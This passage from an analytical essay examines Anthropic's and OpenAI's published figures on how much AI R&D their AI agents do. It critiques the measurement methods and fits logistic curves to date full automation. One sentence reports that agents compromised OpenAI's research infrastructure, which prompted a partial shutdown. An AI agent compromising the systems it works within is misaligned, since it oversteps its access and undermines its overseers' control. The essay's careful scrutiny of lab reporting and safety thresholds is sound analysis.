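The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much modeling choices can matter. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, and the project attributes more of that change to better modeling than to new evidence. Among other things, the older model left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. New evidence then moved the forecast earlier. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's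 median date for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

Kwa thinks a backtest of the simpler model is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little AI R&D before 2025. The reason is sound, but it leaves the model's forecast of automation untested. Kwa suggests several ways to replace the guesses with measurements, such as repeating uplift studies over time, giving older models the tasks that people now give newer ones, and listing what labs automate each year.

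Testing the curve would take a while even with good measurements. With Kwa's ranges for the starting share and 1/v, and effective compute growing 13x a year, AI's share at the start of 2027 could be between 38% and 85%, so almost any plausible measurement would fit. A stronger test would use several measurements from the same lab to estimate the slope, then check whether the slope holds as AI moves on to harder tasks.

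## What share of research work do the labs say AI now does?

Kwa's forecast starts from a guess that AI was doing 25% to 50% of AI R&D in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since used their own records to publish figures on code, research tasks and how long agents run.

### Code

The labs' figures on code cover the longest period. Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

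The one figure in between is from January 2026, when an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code company-wide. Most of the rise therefore seems to have happened during 2025. The January range is too wide to show whether the share rose further by May.

Some people at Anthropic give higher numbers. According to Fortune, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, says that AI now writes all of his code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more for the whole company. A footnote from Anthropic explains most of the gap. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure counts only lines that reached production and that the company's records can attribute to Claude. Those records miss some of Claude's lines. The lines not credited to Claude also include files that ordinary software generates automatically. If Claude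 wrote 820 of 1,000 merged lines, people wrote 100 and other software generated 80, Claude's share would be 82% of all lines but 89% of the lines written by either Claude or a person.

Neither total is quite right for a forecast about AI R&D. The total for production code includes code for Anthropic's consumer products, which fall outside AI R&D, and excludes scripts that researchers run once to test an idea and then delete. The leaders' figure includes such scripts, but it is an estimate rather than a count.

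The amount of code merged per engineer per day has also grown about eightfold since 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of the code merged in the second quarter of 2026, the other 20% was 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, the rest would be 0.8 times that amount. So Claude's share may have risen mostly because Claude added code, and much less because people wrote less. Some of this code would never have existed without AI, whereas the furnaces and cars in earlier substitutions took over work that people already needed done.

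Figures from outside the AI labs are much lower, though also older. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code. Fortune also cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's newer index comes closer to what a forecaster needs because it measures a share of AI R&D work, not just of code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index in September 2026, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how Anthropic divides its compute.

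IT之家 reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks, sampled from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. The company arranged these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. That is about six times as many categories as there are tasks on Epoch AI's list. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

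Anthropic's ratings use Epoch AI's scale, on which Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where a person only supervises. Epoch AI's researchers relied on their own judgment, while Anthropic's ratings come from Claude and describe work at one company. The two sets of ratings could therefore differ for the same task.

In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work and did none of it autonomously. Claude worked at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher on more than 90% of the work, so at least 64% was at exactly level 3, where a person still makes the decisions.

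The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February. A rise of at least 25 percentage points in six months is very fast, but part of the speed may come from how the index counts categories. A category adds nothing to the share that Claude leads at level 3 but counts in full at level 4. If many categories were already close to level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of them up to it within a few months. The share at level 3 or higher would have risen less over the same period if it was already large.

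The index reportedly weights tasks by human working time. If a team spends 30 hours a week on debugging and 10 on planning, and AI leads all of the debugging and none of the planning, then AI leads half of the categories but 75% of the hours. If supervising the debugging later takes only 5 hours a week and the team measures its hours again, AI's share falls to 5 hours out of 15, or 33%. A forecaster would want weights fixed at the hours people would need without AI. Otherwise AI's progress on a task shrinks that task's weight, and the index could level off even as AI takes over more work.

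The February value of 1% and Kwa's starting guess of 25% to 50% could both be right. Kwa's share is closest to the fraction of working hours that AI replaces, and AI can replace many hours without leading any work. Suppose that in February Claude collaborated on 70% of the work and halved the hours that people needed for it. It would have replaced 35% of all hours while leading almost none of the work. So neither the 1% for February nor the 26% for August is a suitable starting share for Kwa's equations.

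The same distinction explains why the index and the figures for code differ. An engineer can describe a change, have Claude write every line of it, correct the result and decide when to merge it. Claude's share of the code is then 100%, but the work counts only as "collaborates" in the index. The index also covers planning, reading results and talking to colleagues, which produce little or no code.

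### Tasks that agents finish

OpenAI has focused on how well its agents do the work researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covers the year up to August. A follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate reportedly rose from 13% to 35%.

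The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that these percentages are shares of the tasks researchers chose to delegate to agents, not of all OpenAI's research. To calculate the agents' share of all the work, we would also need to know how much researchers delegate. Suppose a team had 100 tasks of two to four hours in March and delegated 20 of them. At a success rate of 23%, agents finished about 5. If the team delegated 60 out of 100 in October, agents finished about 28 at the new rate. Their share of all such tasks would have grown nearly sixfold while their success rate doubled. If the team had delegated 20 in both months, the share would have grown only from about 5% to 9%.

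The 46% is also an average over very different kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents had a 79% success rate on training-run checks but a 75% failure rate on code for running finished models.

The September report explains how OpenAI had measured AI agents' success up to July. A second agent reviewed each session, estimated how long the task would have taken a person, and judged whether the first had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and left points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users off its trend chart. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths.

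But in that report, a task could count as a success even if a person helped. Over the last six months of the period, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If agents had succeeded at 60% of such tasks, unaided successes would have made up less than 30% of all such tasks. The September success rates and the unaided rates in the November report therefore do not form a single series.

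The difference also matters for OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of their delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help. This is consistent with the announcement, since an intern may ask for help and the definition doesn't require success every time. But a forecaster who took the announcement to mean that agents reliably do several days of research unaided would set the starting point of the forecast far too high.

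Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds in sessions run by its staff. A Claude model judges whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic divides the sessions into trivial, routine and substantial tasks, and open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. The success rate on open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025.

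In one example, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging option causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two to three days.

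Anthropic's higher figure (76%, against OpenAI's 46%) doesn't show that its agents are better, because OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person and Anthropic sorts them by how clearly the user can specify the problem. These measures can differ, since an open-ended question might take a person only 20 minutes. Anthropic also warns that changes in what staff ask for can move its success rates in the short term. Within one company, the trend is more informative than the level, provided that people keep delegating similar tasks.

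### Agent running time

OpenAI also compares how long its agents run with how long its people work. It adds up the running time of all the agents in its research organization and counts every eight hours as one agent-workday. Before June 2026, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour day that a person works. The count includes agents that run in parallel and subagents, which are agents that other agents start. A single agent running around the clock would account for 3 of the 3.1 agent-workdays by itself, whether or not it produced anything.

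If agents run for 3.1 days for each day that people work, they account for 3.1/4.1, or about 76%, of the combined time. That share was below 50% before June. It is a valid measure of time but not of work done, because the value of an agent-hour varies widely. In the case of the crashing jobs, two agent-hours replaced two or three days of human work. In an AI safety project that Anthropic describes, agents ran for a total of 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour workdays, on a problem that two people had worked on for about a week. The agents got much further but used about ten times as many workdays.

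OpenAI also defines the human side of the ratio broadly, counting every member of its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its records cover most but not all use of coding agents, which would make the true ratio somewhat higher than 3.1.

The November report reportedly gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. If OpenAI averaged this over the same staff and the same working days as before, agent time per person nearly doubled in about three months or less. But "per researcher" could mean a narrower group. If only 70% of the research organization counted as researchers in the new figure, August's ratio of 3.1 would have been 4.4 on the new basis, and the increase since then would be much smaller. A forecaster would need to know that the two figures use the same definition before fitting a trend to them.

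The August reading also came at an unusual time. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. New restrictions followed on August 7. These events could have reduced agent use by making experiments harder to run, or increased it by giving agents a lot of software to repair.

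The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI also grew quickly, from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by the time of the November report, at the prices outside customers pay. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reaches a similar rate by fitting trends whose growth rate can change at certain dates. Use is very uneven. In August, one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day, over 11 times the median, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users in the November data. These heavy users raise the average, so the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays probably overstates what a typical researcher had running.

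Dollars and running time have no upper limit, so neither can follow a logistic curve toward 100%. They also don't measure how much work agents complete. The unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double, while spending was doubling about every month. Researchers may be delegating many more tasks or letting agents spend more on each attempt. A price cut would also lower the dollar figure without changing what the agents do.

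OpenAI sorts its agents' activity by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. The breakdown measures only the text that the agents produce, counted in tokens (short pieces of words), so it shows how agents divide their effort among kinds of research but leaves out the human part of the work. Anthropic has published a figure with the same limitation. According to IT之家, the company analyzed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August, but there is no count of human decisions to compare them with.

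### The series so far

Two readings are enough to fit a line on the logit scale but not to test whether the trend is linear, so these series will become much more useful if the companies repeat the measurements. OpenAI says it will keep reporting and that the law should require companies to do so. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures from inside the company. It also expects the numbers to change if AI developers agree to slow down, in which case later readings would be a poor test of the earlier trend.

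Competition limits how much detail either company will release. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment and described the purpose as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A breakdown by task would help forecasters more than broad averages do, but it would also reveal more to competitors.

| Source | What it counts | Total | Dated values |
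|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines that records attribute to Claude | Lines merged into production code | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 |
| Fortune | Code written by AI, from an Anthropic spokesperson | Code company-wide | 70–90% in January 2026 |
| IT之家 | Work that Claude leads | Anthropic's AI R&D work, reportedly weighted by human working time | Under 1% in February 2026; about 26% in August |
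| IT之家 | Work at "collaborates" or higher | Same as above | Over 90% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Sessions that succeed without corrections | Claude Code sessions on open-ended problems | About 26% in November 2025; 76% in May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Tasks that agents finish unaided | Delegated tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March 2026; 46% in October |
| OpenAI | Tasks that agents finish unaided | Delegated tasks of four to eight hours | Reportedly 13%, rising to 35% |
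| OpenAI | Agent-workdays | Per human workday in the research organization | Below 1 before June 2026; 3.1 in mid-August |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays | Per researcher, possibly on a different basis | Reportedly 5.7 in the November 2026 report |

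## How far can the figures on automated work be trusted?

The labs' figures on automated work contain several kinds of error. Overstating the odds makes a forecast's dates too early. If the overstatement grows over time, it also makes the slope too steep, so the takeover looks faster than it is.

### Researchers choose what to delegate

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. As people learn what agents are good at, they may hand over better-suited tasks each month, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI reports that the mix of tasks did change, with research and infrastructure code dominating in January 2026 and technical help and the monitoring of runs growing notably by August.

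Such a change can matter a lot, because agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but only 25% of tasks that involved code for serving finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring went from one task in ten to four in ten, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's sorting of tasks by length doesn't rule this out, since the same length band can contain both kinds.

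The success rate could also understate how much agents have improved if researchers hand over harder work as soon as agents can manage the easier work. OpenAI finds that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

The level of the success rate is easier to judge than its trend, and is almost certainly higher than the rate agents would achieve on all of a lab's research. Anthropic (2026) found in its *Economic Index*, which studies how people use Claude, that Claude succeeded half the time on chat-app tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. The figure was 3.5 hours through the interface that businesses mostly use, and about 2 hours on METR's benchmark. People in the chat app can split a big task into steps, correct Claude along the way, and avoid tasks they expect it to fail.

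### Help from people

OpenAI's September success rates include tasks that needed a person's help, while its November rates don't. The September method overstates how many working hours AI replaces, and the November method understates it.

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a person six hours. They finish 25 alone and another 35 with an hour of human help each. Their success rate is 25% if we count only the tasks they finished alone, and 60% if we include those finished with help. The agents save 325 of the 600 hours, or 54%, before we subtract the time people spend on instructions, checking and failed attempts.

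Now suppose the agents improve and finish all 60 tasks alone. The unaided rate more than doubles, from 25% to 60%, but the share of hours saved rises only from 54% to 60%. OpenAI's unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, and a curve fitted to that rate could greatly exaggerate how fast AI is replacing human time for the same reason. To correct for this, forecasters would need to know how many minutes people spent helping, because a count of interventions gives a one-line hint the same weight as an afternoon of rewriting.

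### The case against lines of code

Lines of code are easy to count, but AI may use more of them to do the same job. In a July 2026 note, Kwa draws on a METR trial from early 2025 that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. The ten developers who finished tasks of both kinds added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a 95% range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy", and the AI systems in the trial are now old.

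If AI needs 1.83 lines to do what a person does in one, AI that wrote 80% of the lines did 69% of the work. The ends of Kwa's range give 77% and 61%. The slope doesn't change as long as the ratio stays constant.

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth in Anthropic's code. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise. But Kwa points out that researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it bloat, in which case the error from verbosity would grow with automation.

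AI also makes it easy to write code that hardly anyone needs. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa suggests that such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code, and that people may write some of it because working with agents is fun. If AI wrote 800 of 1,000 lines and half of those 800 were worth a tenth as much as normal code, AI's share of the value would again be about 69%.

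Another problem is that Anthropic's figure for code per person averages over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so a salesperson who starts coding can lower it. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to matter much.

### Comparing work with and without AI

Hours are a better measure than lines, but estimating the hours AI saved requires knowing how long the work would have taken without it. METR's trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about this. Sixteen experienced developers on major open-source projects listed their tasks in advance. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task and compared how long the tasks took with and without it. Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* reports that predictions beforehand ranged from 24% to 40% faster with AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards,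 the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown is out of date, since it came from the tools of February to June 2025, and Kwa attributes the mistaken belief partly to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. Even so, the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust surveys in which lab employees estimate their own gains. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's survey of its staff gave little evidence about risk, citing the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. A constant bias in such surveys would do limited harm to a forecast, but the bias may have changed. Developers who overrated AI when it slowed them down may underrate it, or overrate it by a different amount, now that it is much better.

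METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only 2 with it. Such choices can hide most of the benefit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each need ten hours by hand. If AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two, it saves 45% of the time overall. If the developer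 submits only the five tasks with small savings, the trial shows a saving of 10%.

METR had also cut the trial's pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while their AI agents ran, so they had trouble reporting how long any one task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

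METR has proposed several remedies, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. But the basic difficulty will probably get worse in AI labs, because as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be willing to do it by hand, and eventually fewer will have kept up the skill. Comparing work with and without AI will then be hardest when AI's share is close to its ceiling, where the logit scale also magnifies small errors.

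### Two attempts at an upper bound

Because such trials have become difficult, researchers have asked AI models to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated the time an experienced engineer would have needed. METR measured the time the staff spent by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

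The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average. METR treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on how much more productive each person became, because people use agents where they expect them to help, and specialists would have done their own tasks faster than the generic engineer assumed in the model's estimates. Time away from the agent also lowers the overall gain. A researcher who gets four times as much done in four hours of coding, and nothing extra in four hours of meetings, gets 2.5 times as much done over the day.

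We can convert the ratios into shares of the hours the assisted tasks would have taken without AI. A ratio of 1.5 means AI replaced a third of those hours, and a ratio of 13 means it replaced 92%. Seven people at one organization in one month therefore cover most of the S-curve, and a lab's average could easily change depending on who is in the sample.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how many hours each accepted change would have taken a person without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day that any of 41 core contributors worked.

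| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated unaided work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

If the estimates are right, nobody could have produced the output in the last column by hand in a day, even without sleeping. The share of such days rose from 2% to 8% over the year, but the 2% represents only about two days in the first quarter, so the increase since late 2025 is better evidence than the full-year rise.

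The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order by time taken, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the real times were twice the estimates, the figure for the latest quarter would be 25%, not 8%. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the level, provided that the models' bias didn't vary with the kind of code. Epoch AI calls the result only an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. People who build a coding agent probably also use one more than most researchers do.

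### AI as the judge

AI judges also produced OpenAI's estimates of task length and success and the ratings in Anthropic's index. METR is one of the few groups to have checked such a judge against people, though with only 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most were higher. If OpenAI's judge has the same bias, some tasks in its four-to-eight-hour band would take a person only two to four hours, and OpenAI's agents look more capable than they are.

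Judges can also mistake failure for success. METR's judge tended to assume that a task had succeeded when the user left without complaining. Automatic tests don't fully solve this problem. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes, which is sensible for accuracy but probably favors tasks like fixing a crash over ones like interpreting a strange result. All of these errors make AI's performance look better than it is.

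The main risk for Anthropic's index is misclassifying work at the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads". In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, and at least 64% was one level below, at "collaborates". A slightly more lenient judge that moved a tenth of that work up a level would raise the share Claude leads to about 32%. Anthropic could accidentally cause such a jump by replacing the judge with a newer model, and it would look like a month of fast automation.

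### Work that appears and disappears

AI also changes what work there is to do. For this reason, a reader of a Redwood Research post called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure.

The amount of new work can be large. One METR staff member reviewed eight code changes made with Claude Code and judged that about three and a half of them, making up about 47% of the estimated time, would not have existed without AI. In an Anthropic survey that METR cites, staff said the same of 27% of their work with Claude.

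Suppose AI does work that would take people 60 hours, and people do another 40 hours themselves, so AI's share is 60%. If 27% of AI's work is new, meaning people would not have done it without AI, then AI has taken over 44 of the 84 hours that people would have worked, or 52%. If 47% is new, AI has taken over only 44% of the old work. The proportion of new work has probably been growing as agents get cheaper and easier to use. If so, a curve fitted to shares calculated like the 60% figure is too steep.

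Old work also disappears. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel have declined too. If agents now answer researchers' questions, AI has taken over part of the research work, but a task list compiled afterwards might omit it. Anthropic built its list from records of July 2026, so the list could miss work that AI had already made unnecessary, which would make AI's share look too low. It could also include work that exists only because of AI, which would make the share look too high.

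### What the companies have reason to say

AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate how much of their work is automated, since a high figure may impress investors and customers. But they also have an incentive to understate it, since this may help them avoid regulation or stay below a threshold in their own safety policies.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. It said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety assessments. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording wasn't false,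 but readers could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside assessors can correct some of this. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on its autumn assessment of Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its AI. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized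 redactions.

Anthropic still decided what METR could examine and publish. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It could redact any information that wasn't already public, although METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Congress should obtain the full report. He also points out that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team found what it was looking for. Publishing the full report might not settle the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

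A figure can be unsuitable for a forecast even after an assessor confirms it. If METR verified that Claude led 26% of the work on Anthropic's list, the list and the rating scale would still have the same problems.

### A series that forecasters could use

A usable series would start with a random sample of all the research work in a lab, including work that nobody delegated. The lab would keep the same list of tasks over time and weight each task by the hours people would need to do it without AI. Epoch AI's list could serve as a starting point. New tasks would go in a separate total until the lab had enough information to decide how to treat them. Tasks that people no longer did would stay on the list, with a note of whether AI had taken them over or nobody needed them any more.

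For each sampled task, the lab would record how many minutes people spent instructing the AI, helping it and checking its work. Human experts would rate some of the same tasks without seeing the AI judge's answers. Whenever the lab changed its judge, both the old and new judges would rate the same batch of work, so that forecasters could distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the research. Small experiments with fixed tasks, like those METR has proposed, could check the estimates of how long the work takes without AI while people can still do it by hand.

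The sample needn't be enormous. With 2,000 randomly chosen tasks and a share of 26%, the 95% margin of sampling error would be about two percentage points. A slightly lenient judge could easily cause a bigger error, so spending money on human ratings would improve the estimate more than enlarging the sample.

A lab could publish the share of its work that is automated, with a margin of error, without revealing how it trains its models. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to admit could check the underlying records. The main drawback is the time it would take. A lab that began in January 2027 and reported every quarter would have only five readings by January 2028. The invented series also had five readings, and ceilings of 50%, 80% and 100% fitted it equally well.

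## What dates does a logistic curve give when fitted to the labs' figures?

Most of the labs' measures have only two usable readings. Two readings are enough to determine a logistic curve if we assume a ceiling of 100%, so each measure gives a takeover time and a full set of dates. The dates below are illustrations, not published forecasts, unless a forecaster is named.

Let the share be f₁ at time t₁ and f₂ at time t₂. The slope is the rise in the logit divided by the time between the readings:

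k = [logit(f₂) − logit(f₁)]/(t₂ − t₁)

The takeover time is 4.39/k months. After the second reading, it takes [logit(f) − logit(f₂)]/k months for the share to reach any higher level f. We place each reading in the middle of its month.

### Merged code

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. If we take these as 3% and 80%, the logit rose by 4.86 in 15 months, from −3.48 to 1.39, which gives a slope of 0.324 per month and a takeover time of 13.6 months. On this curve, Claude's share passed 50% in early January 2026 and 90% around the start of August, and it reaches 99% in March 2027. The starting value is imprecise, but the takeover time changes little if we vary it, to 12.5 months for a start of 2% and 15.2 months for 5%.

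The line may not have been straight. Anthropic describes two bends in the amount of code each engineer merges, one in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and one in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. If Claude's share changed pace at the same times, 0.324 is an average of several slopes, and there is no particular reason to expect the next slope to equal it.

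The fit left out the January 2026 figure, so that figure can be used to check it. The curve gives 52% for that month, while Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune 70% to 90%. A logistic curve drawn through 3% in February 2025 and 70% in January 2026 would have forecast 92% for May, or 96% if the January figure were 80%. Anthropic then reported "more than 80%". Either the rise slowed sharply after January or the spokesperson was counting more kinds of code. The second explanation seems likelier, since Anthropic's leaders include scripts in their own estimates.

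A later statement is too vague to check the curve against. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report attributed a "large majority" of merged production code to Claude. The curve gives 91% for that month, but 80% would also be a large majority.

The ceiling of 100% is also slightly too high for this measure, because ordinary software generates some of the lines. If it generates 8% of them, Claude's share can't exceed 92%. Refitting the curve with that ceiling moves the date for 90% from the start of August to late October 2026, and the curve never reaches 99%.

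### Work that Claude leads

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August, as The Rundown AI also reports. Leading means that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises. Using 1% for February, the logit rose from −4.60 to −1.05 in six months, which gives a slope of 0.59 per month and a takeover time of 7.4 months. On this curve, Claude would have passed 50% in early October 2026, and would reach 90% around the start of February 2027 and 99% around June.

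Because the first value was below 1%, this slope is a minimum. If the February share was 0.5%, the takeover time falls to 6.2 months and the date for 90% moves to early January 2027. If it was 0.1%, the curve reaches 90% in late November 2026. The difference between 1% and 0.1% is as large on the logit scale as the difference between 50% and 91%, so rounding the first value to 1% can move the date by two months, even though the change would barely show on an ordinary chart.

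The choice of AI judge to rate the work has a fairly small effect on the dates. A slightly more lenient judge could have put the August share at 32% instead of 26%, and the curve would then reach 90% about four weeks earlier.

We can't use this fit to date full automation, because Claude performed none of the measured work autonomously in August, and a share of zero has no logit. We also can't fit a curve to the share at "collaborates" or higher, which was over 90% in August, without an earlier value.

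Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the same data and got later dates than the logistic curve gives. Mowshowitz quotes him as projecting that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with "plausibly near full automation" by the end of that year. A straight line through the shares themselves, which rises about 4.2 percentage points a month, is closer to Todd's projection. It reaches about 70% in mid-2027, 90% in late November and 95% at the end of the year. The logistic curve reaches 90% almost ten months earlier.

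It's hard to say which is more sensible. The logistic curve requires the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads to rise by almost 10 percentage points in the month before a reading of 26%, and by nearly 15 points a month around the midpoint in the autumn of 2026. That could happen if many kinds of task were already close to moving from "collaborates" to "leads", but that pace seems unlikely to continue once they have moved.

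### Success rates

OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The logit rose from −1.21 to −0.16 in seven months, so the slope is 0.15 per month and the takeover time is 29 months. On this curve, the rate would pass 50% in mid-November 2026 and reach 90% in early February 2028.

That date is within weeks of OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because an agent that finishes 90% of the half-day tasks it is given could still be unable to run a research project.

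This fit is much more sensitive to errors in the data than the one for code, because the two readings are close together on the logit scale. If each rate were wrong by three percentage points and the true values were 26% and 43%, the takeover time would be 40 months and the rate would reach 90% in September 2028. If the true values were instead 20% and 49%, the takeover time would be 23 months and the rate would reach 90% in October 2027.

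Longer tasks provide a check. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, which gives a takeover time of 24 months. This line is steeper than the one for shorter tasks and crosses it in about December 2027, at a success rate of 87%. After that, agents would succeed more often at tasks that take a person a full day than at tasks that take a morning. This could happen if researchers chose the longer tasks very carefully, but more likely at least one of the two slopes won't last.

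Anthropic's success rate on open-ended problems rose from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026. A logistic curve fitted to these figures gives a takeover time of 12 months and reaches 90% in August 2026. Takeover times therefore differ by a factor of 2.4 between two companies that seem to measure the same thing, how often agents succeed at what staff ask of them.

These success rates don't measure agents' share of research work, because they leave out the tasks people kept for themselves. Including those tasks can completely change the forecast. In the earlier example, where a team went from delegating 20% of its two-to-four-hour tasks to delegating 60%, the takeover time is 15 months when calculated from agents' share of all such tasks, compared with 29 months when calculated from their success rate. If the team kept delegating only 20%, agents could never do more than a fifth of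 those tasks, however reliable they became.

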